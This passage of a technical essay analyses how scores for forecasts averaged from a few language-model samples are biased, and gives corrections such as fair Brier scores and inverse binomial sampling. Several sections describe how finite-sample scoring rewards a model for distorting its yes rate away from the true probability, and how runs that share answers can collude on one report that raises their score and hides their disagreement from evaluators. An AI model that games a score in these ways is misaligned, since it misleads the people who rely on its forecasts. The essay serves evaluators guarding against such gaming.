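| 5 | 0.925 | 0.806 | 0.668 |
| 10 | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.649 |

A forecast from ten votes scores worse than the constant forecast with a floor of 0.001 and better with a floor of 0.01. A log score for vote shares therefore means little unless the evaluator reports both the floor and k.

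Smoothing looks best in the table partly because 0.7 is far from both 0 and 1, and clipping can do better on rare events. If an event has a 1% chance and the model answers yes 1% of the time, ten votes will usually all be no, and smoothing turns them into a forecast of 8%. The expected score is then 0.120 with smoothing and 0.076 with clipping at 0.001, while the limit is 0.056.

Van Opheusden and colleagues use a variant, (s + 1)/(k + 1), where s counts the samples that match the observation. It works as an estimate for the outcome that occurred, but not as a forecast, because the values for yes and no add up to more than 1.

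### Why no correction for votes is exact

No correction to the log score of k votes can remove the penalty exactly without changing the forecasts.

Suppose the event has happened, so the limit score is −ln θ, and let f(s) be any estimate of it from s yes votes. The expected value of the estimate is

Σ C(k, s) θ^s (1 − θ)^(k−s) f(s),

where s runs from 0 to k and C(k, s) is the number of ways to choose which votes are yes. Whatever f is, this is a polynomial in θ of degree at most k. An unbiased estimate would need the polynomial to equal −ln θ. But differentiating the polynomial k + 1 times gives zero, while no derivative of −ln θ is zero anywhere, so the two can't agree even over a short range of yes rates. Taking account of the order of the votes doesn't help, since the probability of any particular sequence is also a polynomial in θ.

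By the same argument, the Brier score needs at least two votes. Its limit score when the event happens is (1 − θ)², which is quadratic in θ, while the expected value of any function of one vote is linear in θ. Two votes, v₁ and v₂, are enough because the product of their errors, (v₁ − y)(v₂ − y), has expected value (θ − y)². This product is 1 if both votes are wrong and 0 otherwise. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* reaches the same minimum by showing that a score of a single vote that never favours a wrong yes rate cannot depend on the vote.

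*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) applies the two-sample idea to language models whose probabilities are too hard to compute. The Brier score over many possible answers includes the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent samples match. Two samples and the true text therefore give an unbiased estimate of the score.

The impossibility proof assumes a fixed k, and an evaluator who drops that condition can estimate the limit log score without bias. In inverse binomial sampling, the evaluator waits until the outcome is in and then draws votes until one matches it. If the first match comes on draw K, the estimated log score is

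1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1),

or 0 if the first vote matches. To see why this works, let q be the chance that a vote matches. The term 1/j enters the sum only if the first j votes all miss, which has probability (1 − q)^j. The expected total is therefore the sum of (1 − q)^j/j over all j, and that is the standard series for −ln q.

A match takes 1/q draws on average, so rare outcomes take many draws. But if the yes rate equals the event's probability π, the average is π/π + (1 − π)/(1 − π) = 2 draws per question, whatever π is. Van Opheusden and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate never exceeds about 1.64. On a benchmark of 500 questions, sampling would then give the mean score a standard error of at most 0.06. They prefer this random error to the bias of a fixed k because it averages out over many observations and the bias doesn't. If the forecaster is an agent that searches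 the web, any draws made after the forecast date need a search tool that returns only pages from before that date.

For stated probabilities, a jackknife removes most of the penalty without extra samples. *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) describes the method and credits it to Nowozin. The evaluator computes the score of the mean of all k samples and the average score of the k means that leave one sample out, then takes k times the first minus (k − 1) times the second. This exactly cancels a penalty of the form c/k, leaving only smaller terms. For the model that gives 0.5 or 0.9, the jackknife changes the bias with five samples from 0.021 to −0.003, but it also makes the estimate noisier. The method doesn't work for raw votes, because when there is only one yes vote, leaving it out gives a mean of zero.

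### Ensembles turned into normal distributions

Meteorologists have an exact correction for the log score, but it applies to quantities such as temperature and depends on a strong assumption. Each member of the ensemble predicts a number, and the forecaster issues a normal distribution with the members' mean and variance. The log score is the negative logarithm of this distribution's density at the observed value.

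This score also gets worse when the ensemble is small. If the members happen to lie close together, the forecast is too narrow and the observation can fall far out in its tail. In *The ensemble-adjusted Ignorance Score for forecasts issued as normal distributions*, Siegert, Ferro and colleagues (2019) drew ensembles of five from the same normal distribution as the observations. The resulting forecasts scored more than 0.5 worse on average than the true distribution, whose expected score is 1.42. They point out that with fewer than four members the expected score is infinite, as it is when votes can be unanimous.

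The correction assumes that the members are independent draws from a normal distribution, which determines the exact distributions of the sample mean and variance and therefore the exact penalty. With m members, the corrected score multiplies the squared-error term by (m − 3)/(m − 1) and subtracts a quantity that depends only on m. Its expected value equals the score of an infinite ensemble when m is at least four.

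The seasonal temperature forecasts mentioned earlier covered 30 European summers. Siegert and colleagues compared them with a climatology, an ensemble made of the temperatures observed in other years. A 29-member climatology scored better than ten members of the weather model on the ordinary score, but the weather model scored better at every ensemble size once the score was corrected. With the correction, the unbiased forecasts also scored better than the artificially biased ones at every size. In tests with skewed, heavy-tailed and two-peaked ensembles, some bias remained in the score, but always much less than without the correction.

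*Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (Leutbecher and Baran, 2024) extends the correction to joint forecasts of d numbers, such as the wind at several heights. The extended correction needs more than d + 2 ensemble members. For a reliable ensemble of m members, the penalty is about d(d + 3)/(4m). As a rule of thumb, the penalty for both ensembles and votes is the number of quantities the forecaster estimates from the samples, divided by twice the number of samples. A vote share requires one estimate, which gives the 1/(2k) above, and a single normal distribution requires two, which gives 1/m. A joint forecast of 12 numbers requires 90 estimates of means, variances and covariances.

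Leutbecher and Baran tested this on ECMWF forecasts from autumn 2023. For 12 wind components, a 100-member ensemble forecasting 15 days ahead had a better ordinary score than a 24-member ensemble forecasting two days ahead. Across 13 kinds of joint forecast, the correction removed about 97% or more of the score difference between 16 and 100 members at two days. At five days, when the ensembles were further from a normal distribution, it removed at least 88%.

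### Mislabelled outcomes

Clipping can improve the log score even when the forecasts contain no sampling error. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a benchmark that records the wrong outcome with probability η on every question. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two forecasters know them. The first reports them unchanged, while the second raises any below t to t and lowers any above 1 − t to 1 − t. With t = 2η/(1 + 2η), the second forecaster's expected log score is better by 2η − ln(1 + 2η).

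One automated method of resolving questions has a reported error rate of 1–5%. At 5%, the best range is 0.09 to 0.91, but the gain is only 0.005 because few of the evenly spread probabilities are near 0 or 1.

The effect is far larger on near-certain questions. If the benchmark's error rate η is 2% and an event has a probability of 0.001, the benchmark records a yes about 2.1% of the time. Forecasting 0.021 instead of the true 0.001 improves the expected log score by 0.044 but the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. Both scores are still proper for the recorded outcome, but that outcome can differ from what happened. So an evaluator who picks the clipping level that gives vote shares the best log score is partly fitting the benchmark's error rate.

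## What a finite number of samples rewards

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests the confidence that language models state in their answers, uses the Brier score for the usual reason that it gives models an incentive to be honest. But when the forecast is an average of k samples, a model can sometimes reduce the finite-sample penalty by moving its forecasts away from the truth.

### How a score influences a model

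*ConfTuner* (2025) trains a model with a Brier loss on the tokens that express its confidence. The paper proves that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token whose value is closest to the model's true chance of being right. The loss is the expected Brier score of a single run, so it includes all the run-to-run variance, and training pushes that variance down.

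The exact form of the reward matters. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives a model a reward for a correct answer and adds a proper score for its stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports p honestly. With the Brier score, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so a more accurate answer always pays more. With the log score at equal weight, it is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The paper points out that this doesn't always rise with p. In fact it falls until p reaches about 0.27, and it stays below zero until p is about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets exactly zero, which beats an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right. Both scores are strictly proper, but propriety takes the event as given, and here the model also chooses the answer whose correctness it is forecasting. (Methods that normalize rewards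 within a group of samples change the incentives again.)

Developers also choose models and prompts by score. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared prompts by Brier score, using three models that scored 0.216, 0.217 and 0.218. One prompt made the score worse by 0.023. The steadier of Murphy's two agents scores about 0.008 better on single runs, which is four times the gap between the best and worst of those three models. Choosing by score can therefore favour a model or prompt with steadier runs over one with better forecasts.

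A prompt may also tell the model which scoring rule will be used. One prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tells the model to minimize its Brier scores. The evidence so far suggests that such announcements have little effect on most models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, then asked again with a notice that answers would be scored by squared error. With the notice, GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as they did between repeated runs of the ordinary prompt. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed substantially more, though the measure used doesn't show in which direction.

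Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models they would get one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is at least 99% confident. The models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence barely changed.

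Both studies used models released in 2025, so newer models may respond more. Neither study tested whether a model adapts to the number of samples. For now, that number is more likely to affect forecasts through training and selection.

### The best yes rate for k votes

Ferro's simplest example has one vote and an event with a chance of one in four. A model that outputs yes a quarter of the time has an expected Brier score of 3/8. A model that never outputs yes has a better expected score, 1/4, even though its forecast is always zero for an event that happens a quarter of the time.

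With k independent votes, the expected score is

(θ − π)² + π(1 − π) + θ(1 − θ)/k.

A model that samples honestly has θ = π, which makes the first term zero. But the last term, the finite-sample penalty, gets smaller as θ moves away from one half. Because the first term is a square, a small step away from π adds almost nothing to it, while the penalty falls in proportion to the step. Some sharpening therefore pays unless π is exactly 0, one half or 1. Setting the derivative to zero,

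2(θ − π) + (1 − 2θ)/k = 0,

gives the best yes rate:

θ* = (2kπ − 1)/(2(k − 1)).

By the formula, θ* is k/(k − 1) times as far from one half as π is. If this gives a value below 0 or above 1, the best rate is 0 or 1, respectively. With a single vote, the expected score is linear in θ, so the best policy is always to give the more likely answer.

For π = 0.25, the best yes rate is 0 with two votes, 0.17 with four and 0.21 with eight, as Ferro reports.

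The formula reaches zero at π = 1/(2k), so a model gets its best expected score by never saying yes to events rarer than that. With ten votes, the threshold is 5%. This happens because the average of k votes can only be a multiple of 1/k. When yes votes are rare, they nearly always come singly and move the forecast from 0 to 1/k, which is closer to π than 0 is only if π is above 1/(2k). Ferro also explains that when π is small, an honest model casts a lone false yes with probability of about kπ, while the event happens with probability π, so the model spoils a perfect forecast about k times as often as the event occurs.

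On a benchmark of events with a 2% chance, a model that answers yes with 2% probability on each of ten samples has an expected score of 0.0216 when its answers are averaged. A model that always answers no gets 0.0200, which is better because lower scores are better, even though it gives the same forecast for a chance of one in a thousand as for one in twenty-five.

The cost of honesty has a simple form. The expected score is a parabola in θ, and its value at π exceeds its minimum by (1 − 1/k)(θ* − π)². As long as θ* lies between 0 and 1, this equals

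(1 − 2π)²/(4k(k − 1)).

When π = 0.7, an honest model, which votes yes with probability π, has an expected score worse than the best achievable by 0.02 with two votes, 0.002 with five and 0.0004 with ten. This gap shrinks roughly as 1/k², much faster than the sampling penalty. With ten votes or more, it should rarely matter outside rare events. With two votes, it can easily change a ranking. A model that always votes yes then scores 0.300, while an honest one scores 0.315 (lower is better).

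A developer can produce this sharpening without retraining the model by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. If the model answers yes or no directly, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 raises a yes rate of 70% to 89%, close to the best rate of 90% for two votes. A developer who chose the temperature with the best Brier score for two votes would end up near 0.4, even if the original yes rates matched the true chances.

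Correlated votes strengthen the incentive to sharpen. If the votes have a correlation ρ that doesn't change with the yes rate θ, the variance of the vote share is θ(1 − θ) multiplied by v = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k, and the best yes rate is 1/(1 − v) times as far from one half as π. With ρ = 0.5 and π = 0.7, the best yes rate is 0.9 even with unlimited votes, because more votes don't remove the shared error. Meteorologists have developed "fair" scores to remove this incentive.

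### Different repairs of the log score reward different distortions

The repair that an evaluator uses to keep the log score of votes finite also determines which distortion pays.

Suppose the evaluator adds one imaginary yes vote and one imaginary no vote. With two sampled votes and π = 0.7, a model that always says yes gets a forecast of 3/4 and an expected score of 0.617, where lower is better. A model with θ = 0.7 scores 0.689, and no yes rate does better than always saying yes. The imaginary votes pull every forecast towards one half, so a more extreme yes rate helps partly by offsetting that pull. The same happens with rare events. If π is 0.01 and there are ten sampled votes, never saying yes scores 0.111 and honest voting scores 0.120.

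Clipping can reward the opposite behaviour. When forecasts are clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999, a unanimous yes on an event that doesn't happen receives a log loss of 6.91. A model can make that outcome rarer by saying yes less often. The table gives the yes rates with the best expected scores for π = 0.7.

| Votes k | Brier score | Log score, one imaginary vote each way | Log score, clipped to 0.001–0.999 |
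|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

With ten votes and clipping, lowering the yes rate from 0.70 to 0.64 improves the expected log score by 0.014, from 0.701 to 0.687. When the evaluator uses imaginary votes instead, raising the rate to 0.73 improves the score by only 0.002. Two developers who tune the same model on the log score of ten votes could therefore move its yes rate in opposite directions if one clips and the other uses imaginary votes.

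### Stated probabilities and noisy judgments

A model that states probabilities can avoid this by giving the same answer every time. If it writes 0.7 on each run, the average is 0.7 whatever k is, so the ordinary proof of propriety applies and misreporting can't improve the model's expected score.

In practice the runs differ, and which limit forecast scores best depends on why they differ. Suppose first that the model always arrives at the right probability but writes it down with some random error, and that the size of the error doesn't depend on the probability. The penalty σ²/k is then the same whatever the model reports on average, so the best limit forecast is still π.

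If the error shrinks near 0 and 1, there is a mild reward for sharpening, as with votes. For the model that gives 0.5 or 0.9, σ² is 19% of μ(1 − μ), the variance of votes with the same mean. If that share stayed the same as the mean changed, the best mean for single runs would be 0.75 instead of 0.7, improving the expected score by about 0.002.

The more important case is a model whose judgment itself varies, for instance because each run finds different articles. Suppose the true probabilities have mean m (the base rate) and variance τ² across questions. Each run gives the true probability plus an independent error of variance σ², and the average of k runs is p̄. Consider forecasts of the form

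m + b(p̄ − m),

where b = 1 leaves the average alone and b = 0 always gives the base rate. The distance of this forecast from π has two parts. Shrinking moves the forecast towards the base rate by (1 − b) times the distance between π and m, and it multiplies the random error by b. The expected squared distance is therefore

(1 − b)²τ² + b²σ²/k.

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

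b = τ²/(τ² + σ²/k).

With τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.0225, the best shrinkage factor is 0.64 for a single run and 0.90 for an average of five. Applying the 0.64 factor to single runs reduces the expected squared distance from 0.0225 to 0.0144, and the Brier score falls by the same 0.0081.

Shrinking forecasts towards the base rate by a factor of b improves the score and also puts the calibration plot back on the diagonal, because b is the slope of that plot in the earlier discussion of small ensembles. For example, if a single run gives 0.8 and the base rate is 0.5, the best straight-line fit is that such events happen only 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.3 = 69% of the time. A forecaster who knew how much its own judgment varied would believe 0.69 after one reading of 0.8, so reporting 0.69 is honest, even though moving towards the base rate for a better score looks like hedging.

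That defence does not apply to the votes. If π is 0.7 and the model votes yes 90% of the time because the evaluator draws two votes, 0.9 is nobody's estimate of the probability, and collecting more votes moves the forecast closer to 0.9 rather than 0.7.

An evaluator can estimate b without knowing the true probabilities. The variance of the averages p̄ across questions is τ² + σ²/k, and the spread of runs on each question gives σ². But the estimate assumes that the limit forecasts are right. If they are too close to one half, as *AIA Forecaster* found for language models, the best factor is larger than the formula gives and may exceed 1.

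### Hedging against a change in conditions

A forecaster that expects conditions to change can also have reason to depart from its best estimate. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* considers a forecaster that knows the distribution of past data exactly but thinks the spread of future data may be larger or smaller by the same factor. For a normal distribution under the log score, the variance of the best normal forecast is the average of the possible variances. If the standard deviation is equally likely to double or halve, this average is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125 times the old variance, so the forecaster should increase the standard deviation by 46%.

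Whether to widen or narrow a forecast depends on the score. For an exponential distribution, the paper proves that widening the forecast improves the continuous ranked probability score, while narrowing it improves the quadratic score, a version of the Brier score for densities. The paper calls both adjustments hedging a proper loss.

The scores disagree because the forecaster has to choose one distribution from a given family and can't issue the mixture of all the possibilities. This problem doesn't arise with yes-or-no events. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 90% chance, but the true odds are equally likely to be three times higher or three times lower. The chance is then either 96% or 75%, and the average, 86%, has the best expected score under every proper scoring rule. A forecaster who accounts for the possible change also believes 86%, so the better-scoring report is the honest one,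 as it was with the noisy judgments.

### Selecting at one k and using another

Shrinking stops being sound when the number of runs changes. To save money, a developer might choose between prompts using one run per question, then average five runs in the finished product. Choosing on single runs favours prompts that produce less extreme forecasts. Averaging then removes most of the random error that justified the shrinking, so the averaged forecasts are less extreme than they should be.

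The table shows the expected squared distance from the true probability in the example above (τ² = 0.04, σ² = 0.0225).

| Runs averaged | No shrinking | Shrunk for one run (b = 0.64) | Shrunk for five runs (b = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0225 | 0.0144 | 0.0186 |
| 5 | 0.0045 | 0.0070 | 0.0040 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.0052 | 0.0004 |

Forecasts shrunk for one run score best of the three on single runs and worst with five. They score worse than the unshrunk forecasts starting at three runs. When five of them are averaged, events forecast at 70% happen about 78% of the time (again with a base rate of 50%). This frequency approaches 81% as the number of runs grows.

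Shrinking for five runs does much less harm when k is wrong, because the shrinkage factor is close to 1. Selection on single runs would produce the underconfident forecasts that *AIA Forecaster* describes, but other parts of training could explain them equally well.

For votes, the mismatch works in the opposite direction and can worsen the score more. If a developer tunes a model on two votes, it may learn to say yes 90% of the time when π is 0.7. If a service then draws 50 votes from that model, the expected Brier score is 0.252, compared with 0.214 if the model said yes 70% of the time and 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%.

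### Averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

The underconfidence of averaged forecasts is an instance of a general theorem. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that any weighted average that gives positive weight to at least two distinct calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated and lacks sharpness.

Suppose an event has a chance of 50%, and two forecasters each receive an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each forecasts 80% or 20%, depending on the clue, and is perfectly calibrated. If both forecast 80%, their average is also 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time. This is because both clues point to yes with probability 0.64 if the event is going to happen and 0.04 if it isn't, and 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. The average is too low because it does not count the second clue as additional evidence.

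Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, measures this underconfidence for a family of scores that includes the Brier score but not the log score. A forecast of p implies an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), the score it would get on average if the event's probability were p. Krüger calls a forecast realistic if its actual score matches its implied score on average. Let D be the average variance among the forecasts on a question. Averaging raises the implied score by D, because the average is closer to one half, and lowers the actual score by D. For an average of realistic forecasts, the actual score is therefore 2D lower, and so better, than the implied score. In the example with two clues, D is 0.029, and the average forecast has an implied score of 0.189 and an actual score of 0.131.

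The same holds for repeated runs of a model, if single runs are calibrated. Shrinking by 0.64 makes them calibrated (on a straight-line fit), and averaging five of them then produces underconfidence, which is the gap between 70% and 78%. If single runs are overconfident, as votes and unshrunk noisy judgments are, averaging first reduces the overconfidence, and whether it then produces underconfidence depends on the errors. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* describes the same tendency in groups of people, whose average forecast moves towards underconfidence as their views become more diverse.

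The right amount of correction also depends on how much of the evidence is separate. If two runs of an agent each produce a forecast of 80% after reading independent reports, the best combined forecast may be well above 80%, but if both read the same article, their agreement adds nothing and 80% is already right. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from the forecasts alone and needs to know whether the runs searched separately.

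### Forecasters who all report the average

So far each run has produced its forecast independently. If forecasters can confer, a proper score no longer rewards individual honesty. *Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) traces this observation to French (1985). If forecasters with different beliefs all report the average of their beliefs, their total reward under the Brier score is higher than if each reported their own, whether or not the event happens.

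In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) give an example with three experts who think the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. Each receives 1 minus their Brier score. If they report honestly, they get a total of 2.38 if it rains and 1.78 if it doesn't. If they all report the average, 60%, they get 2.52 or 1.92, a gain of 0.14 either way. Any common report between 54.6% and 63.7% guarantees them a higher total than honest reporting, and they can share the money so that each of them is better off.

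The gain comes from the variance term in the earlier identity for the average of several Brier scores. That term is zero when all the reports are the same. In the example, the squared deviations from 60% are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09, which add up to 0.14. Because the gain is a sum of squares, it rises quickly with disagreement. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) compares two pairs of forecasters, one with beliefs of 20% and 80% and the other with 40% and 60%. When everyone reports 50%, the first pair gains nine times as much as the second.

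Chun and Shachter also prove that every strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event allows such collusion. They choose a common report that preserves the difference between the group's total reward if the event happens and its total reward if it doesn't. The gain is then the same for both outcomes, and convexity makes it positive. The common report is the ordinary average under the Brier score and the average on the log-odds scale under the log score. For beliefs of 50% and 90%, the log-score report is 75%, which improves the pair's total log score by 0.22 whether or not the event happens.

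Runs of a language model are in the same position as these forecasters if they have access to each other's answers. If Murphy's five runs on the WorldAtlas question had all given their average as the forecast, their mean Brier score would have improved by about 0.04, whether or not the site adopted the new name.

A system can do this without deceiving anyone. An agent might answer the question five times within one run and report the mean. This is a real improvement for a user who pays for the whole run, but it makes single-run scores comparable only between systems that put similar effort into each run.

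Neyman and Roughgarden point out that collusion also prevents the person who pays the experts from seeing whether they disagreed, weighting their opinions differently, or learning which of them is most accurate. An evaluator of language models could not measure run-to-run variance either, because five identical reports have a variance of zero even though another five runs might agree on a different number.

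Neyman and Roughgarden found a strictly proper payment rule that prevents guaranteed gains from collusion. With n experts, it pays each one their own quadratic score, minus (n − 1)² times the score of the other experts' average report, plus a term that depends only on that average. An expert's own report affects only the first part, so an expert acting alone still does best by reporting honestly. A group's total payment depends only on its average report, so the members gain nothing by bringing their reports closer together, and changing the average reduces their payment under at least one outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) notes that experts can still collude in ways that raise every member's expected reward without guaranteeing a gain. An evaluator of language models can protect against collusion more simply by starting every run separately and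 keeping each run's answers out of the others' contexts.

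## Scores corrected for the number of samples

Since the penalty σ²/k doesn't depend on the outcome, an evaluator can estimate it from the samples and subtract it. The result is the corrected Brier score, which meteorologists call the adjusted or fair Brier score. It lets evaluators compare models that were sampled different numbers of times, and it removes the reward for sharpening votes.

### Subtracting the penalty

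The usual estimate of σ² is the sample variance,

s² = Σ(p_i − p̄)²/(k − 1).

The divisor is k − 1 because samples lie closer to their own mean than to μ, so dividing by k would give an estimate that is too small on average. The corrected Brier score is

(p̄ − y)² − s²/k.

The expected value of the first term is (μ − y)² + σ²/k and that of the second is σ²/k. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (μ − y)², the score of the limit forecast.

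Suppose five samples give 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their mean is 0.7, so the raw score is 0.090. The squared deviations add up to 0.10, so s² = 0.025, s²/k = 0.005, and the corrected score is 0.085. If the event had not happened, the score would have fallen by the same 0.005, from 0.490 to 0.485.

The correction is right on average but can be wrong on a single question. If μ is 0.7 here, the raw score happens to be right and the corrected one is 0.005 too low. But the mean of five samples usually differs slightly from μ, and over many questions those differences produce the penalty that the correction removes.

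The same score has a second form that explains it better. Squaring the sum of the errors gives each error times itself, plus the products of errors from different samples:

[Σ(p_i − y)]² = Σ(p_i − y)² + Σ_{i≠j} (p_i − y)(p_j − y).

The left side is k²(p̄ − y)². By the earlier identity for the average of several Brier scores, the first sum on the right is k(p̄ − y)² + (k − 1)s². Subtracting it and dividing by k(k − 1), the number of ordered pairs, gives

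average of (p_i − y)(p_j − y) over pairs of different samples = (p̄ − y)² − s²/k.

In the example, the errors are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in size, and the ten products of two different errors average 0.085.

As with the two votes discussed earlier, the product of two independent errors has an expected value of (μ − y)², with no variance term. The raw score also includes the product of each error with itself, and those terms cause the entire penalty. The pairwise form also shows that the corrected score stays between 0 and 1, because y is either 0 or 1, so all the errors on a question have the same sign and none exceeds 1 in absolute value.

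Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic. It applies a symmetric function to every possible choice of a fixed number of samples and averages the results. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which uses a U-statistic to train language models, proves that all U-statistics are unbiased. The function has the same expected value for every choice of samples, so the average has that expected value too.

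### Predicting the score at another sample count

An evaluator with k samples may want the score that the mean of K samples would get. The penalty would then be σ²/K instead of σ²/k, so the estimate is

(p̄ − y)² − (1/k − 1/K)s².

Ferro and colleagues give this formula for votes, where s² is p̄(1 − p̄) × k/(k − 1). For the five samples above, the formula gives the following.

| Number of samples averaged, K | Estimated Brier score |
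|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1100 |
| 2 | 0.0975 |
| 5 | 0.0900 |
| 10 | 0.0875 |
| Limit | 0.0850 |

The first row equals the average of the five separate scores, and the third equals the raw score. So an evaluator can estimate the score for any of the three targets from the same samples by changing K.

When K is smaller than k, the formula gives the same result as scoring the mean of every possible group of K samples and averaging those scores. This procedure works for any score and any way of combining samples, as long as the scores are finite. In slides on binary forecasts, Ferro notes that the Brier score has an unbiased estimate for every K, but the log score has one only when K is no larger than k.

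Ferro also uses the formula to compare two forecasts with different numbers of members, five and nine in the example. The evaluator estimates both scores at the same K and computes a confidence interval for the difference.

### Why one sample is not enough

With k = 1 the sample variance is zero divided by zero, and no other formula solves this problem. Suppose every event on a benchmark has a 70% chance. One model gives 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability each time it runs. A second model always gives 0.5 on half of the questions and 0.9 on the other half, with the split unrelated to the outcomes. An evaluator who draws one sample per question gets a mixture of 0.5s and 0.9s from either model, with 70% of events happening in each group. Yet the expected score of the limit forecasts is 0.21 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. Adding questions doesn't help, because the data still don't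 distinguish the two models.

An evaluator with only one vote per question can estimate the limit score by assuming that the yes rates are perfectly reliable. The expected score of k averaged votes is then (k + 1)/k times the limit score, so the limit score is half the expected score of a single vote. Ferro and colleagues present this as the fallback for one-member ensembles. The reliability assumption is strong, and it fails badly for the overconfident models in Tippett's simulations. Drawing a second sample on a random subset of the questions is safer, since correcting a benchmark's mean score requires only the average σ².

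### Fair scores

For votes, the expected corrected score is (θ − π)² + π(1 − π), which is lowest at θ = π for any k. On the benchmark of events with a 2% chance, always answering no scored 0.0200 before the correction, better than the 0.0216 for ten honest votes. The correction lowers the honest votes' score to 0.0196, so they now beat always answering no.

Ferro uses this property to define a fair score. Suppose the ensemble members are independent draws from one distribution and the outcome is a draw from another. A score is fair if its expected value, over both the members and the outcome, is best when the two distributions are the same, and strictly fair if it is best only then. For yes-or-no votes, this means the expected score is best when each member votes yes with the event's true probability. The idea comes from an earlier paper by Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson.

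The definition must assume that the members are random draws, because a forecaster free to choose the votes would submit whichever set had the best expected score given their belief about the outcome. With π = 0.7 and five votes, the best set under the corrected Brier score is three yes and two no. Its expected score is 0.16, better than the 0.21 of a perfect forecast. Fair scores are therefore safe only when something other than the forecaster's choice, such as random token selection in separate runs, produces the individual votes.

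#### The condition in Theorem 1

Ferro's Theorem 1 says which scores for votes are fair. Let S(i, y) be the score when i of the k votes are yes and the outcome is y. Apart from some technical restrictions (the score must be finite and ignore the order of the votes), it is fair if

(k − i)[S(i + 1, 0) − S(i, 0)] = i[S(i − 1, 1) − S(i, 1)]

for every i from 0 to k, and if an extra yes vote never improves the score when the event doesn't happen. The bracket on the left is the cost of one more yes vote when the event doesn't happen. The bracket on the right is the cost of one fewer when it does.

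The equation comes from differentiating the expected score with respect to the yes rate θ. At θ = π, the derivative is the sum over i of the left side minus the right side, weighted by the binomial probability of i yes votes. Honest voting can be best for every π only if this sum is zero for every π, which requires each difference to be zero.

The corrected Brier score satisfies the equation. For votes, its pairwise form is the share of pairs in which both votes are wrong, so S(i, 0) = i(i − 1)/(k(k − 1)). One more yes vote then raises the score by 2i/(k(k − 1)) if the event doesn't happen, and one fewer raises it by 2(k − i)/(k(k − 1)) if the event does happen. Both sides of the equation therefore equal 2i(k − i)/(k(k − 1)).

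For the raw Brier score, the left side minus the right side is (k − 2i)/k², which is zero only when the votes split evenly. This difference averages (1 − 2π)/k over the votes of an honest model, which is why the score rewards sharpening.

#### One wrong vote costs nothing

When i = 0, the right side of the condition is zero, so S(1, 0) must equal S(0, 0). Oddly, this means that a single mistaken yes gets the same score as no mistakes when the event doesn't happen. By symmetry, the same is true of a single mistaken no when the event happens. The table compares the two scores for five votes.

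| Wrong votes out of five | Raw Brier score | Corrected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

Every fair score for votes leaves a single wrong vote without a penalty. Ferro traces this to rare events, where an honest model will sometimes cast one false yes vote. If the score penalized that vote, a model could do better by never voting yes. A model with a high error rate is still penalized, because it also gets two or more votes wrong more often. But the missing penalty does mean that the corrected score for one question is not very informative by itself.

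Ferro considers fair scores that treat yes and no alike and run from 0 when every vote is right to 1 when every vote is wrong. With two or three votes, the corrected Brier score is the only such score. With four, the score for two wrong votes can be any value a from 0 to 1/4, and the score for three wrong votes is then 1 − 3a. The corrected Brier score has a = 1/6.

The continuous ranked probability score has a fair version with the same weakness. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), a report on a machine-learning weather model, points out that if all members but one match the observation, the last can take any value without affecting the score. *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), a paper on a model of the upper ocean, shows that a two-member ensemble gets a perfect score if its members are on opposite sides of the observation, however far they are from it.

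To remedy this, *AIFS-CRPS* uses an "almost fair" score, a weighted average of the fair score (weight α, close to 1) and the raw score (weight 1 − α). This weighting removes a fraction α of the penalty for having only k members, which gives the estimated score for an ensemble of K = k/(1 − α) members. With four members and α = 0.95, the almost fair score estimates the score of an 80-member ensemble.

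### When samples depend on one another

All of this assumes independent samples. If every pair of samples has correlation ρ, the corrected score removes only the part of the penalty that shrinks with k, and its expected value is (μ − y)² + ρσ². It also still rewards sharpening correlated votes.

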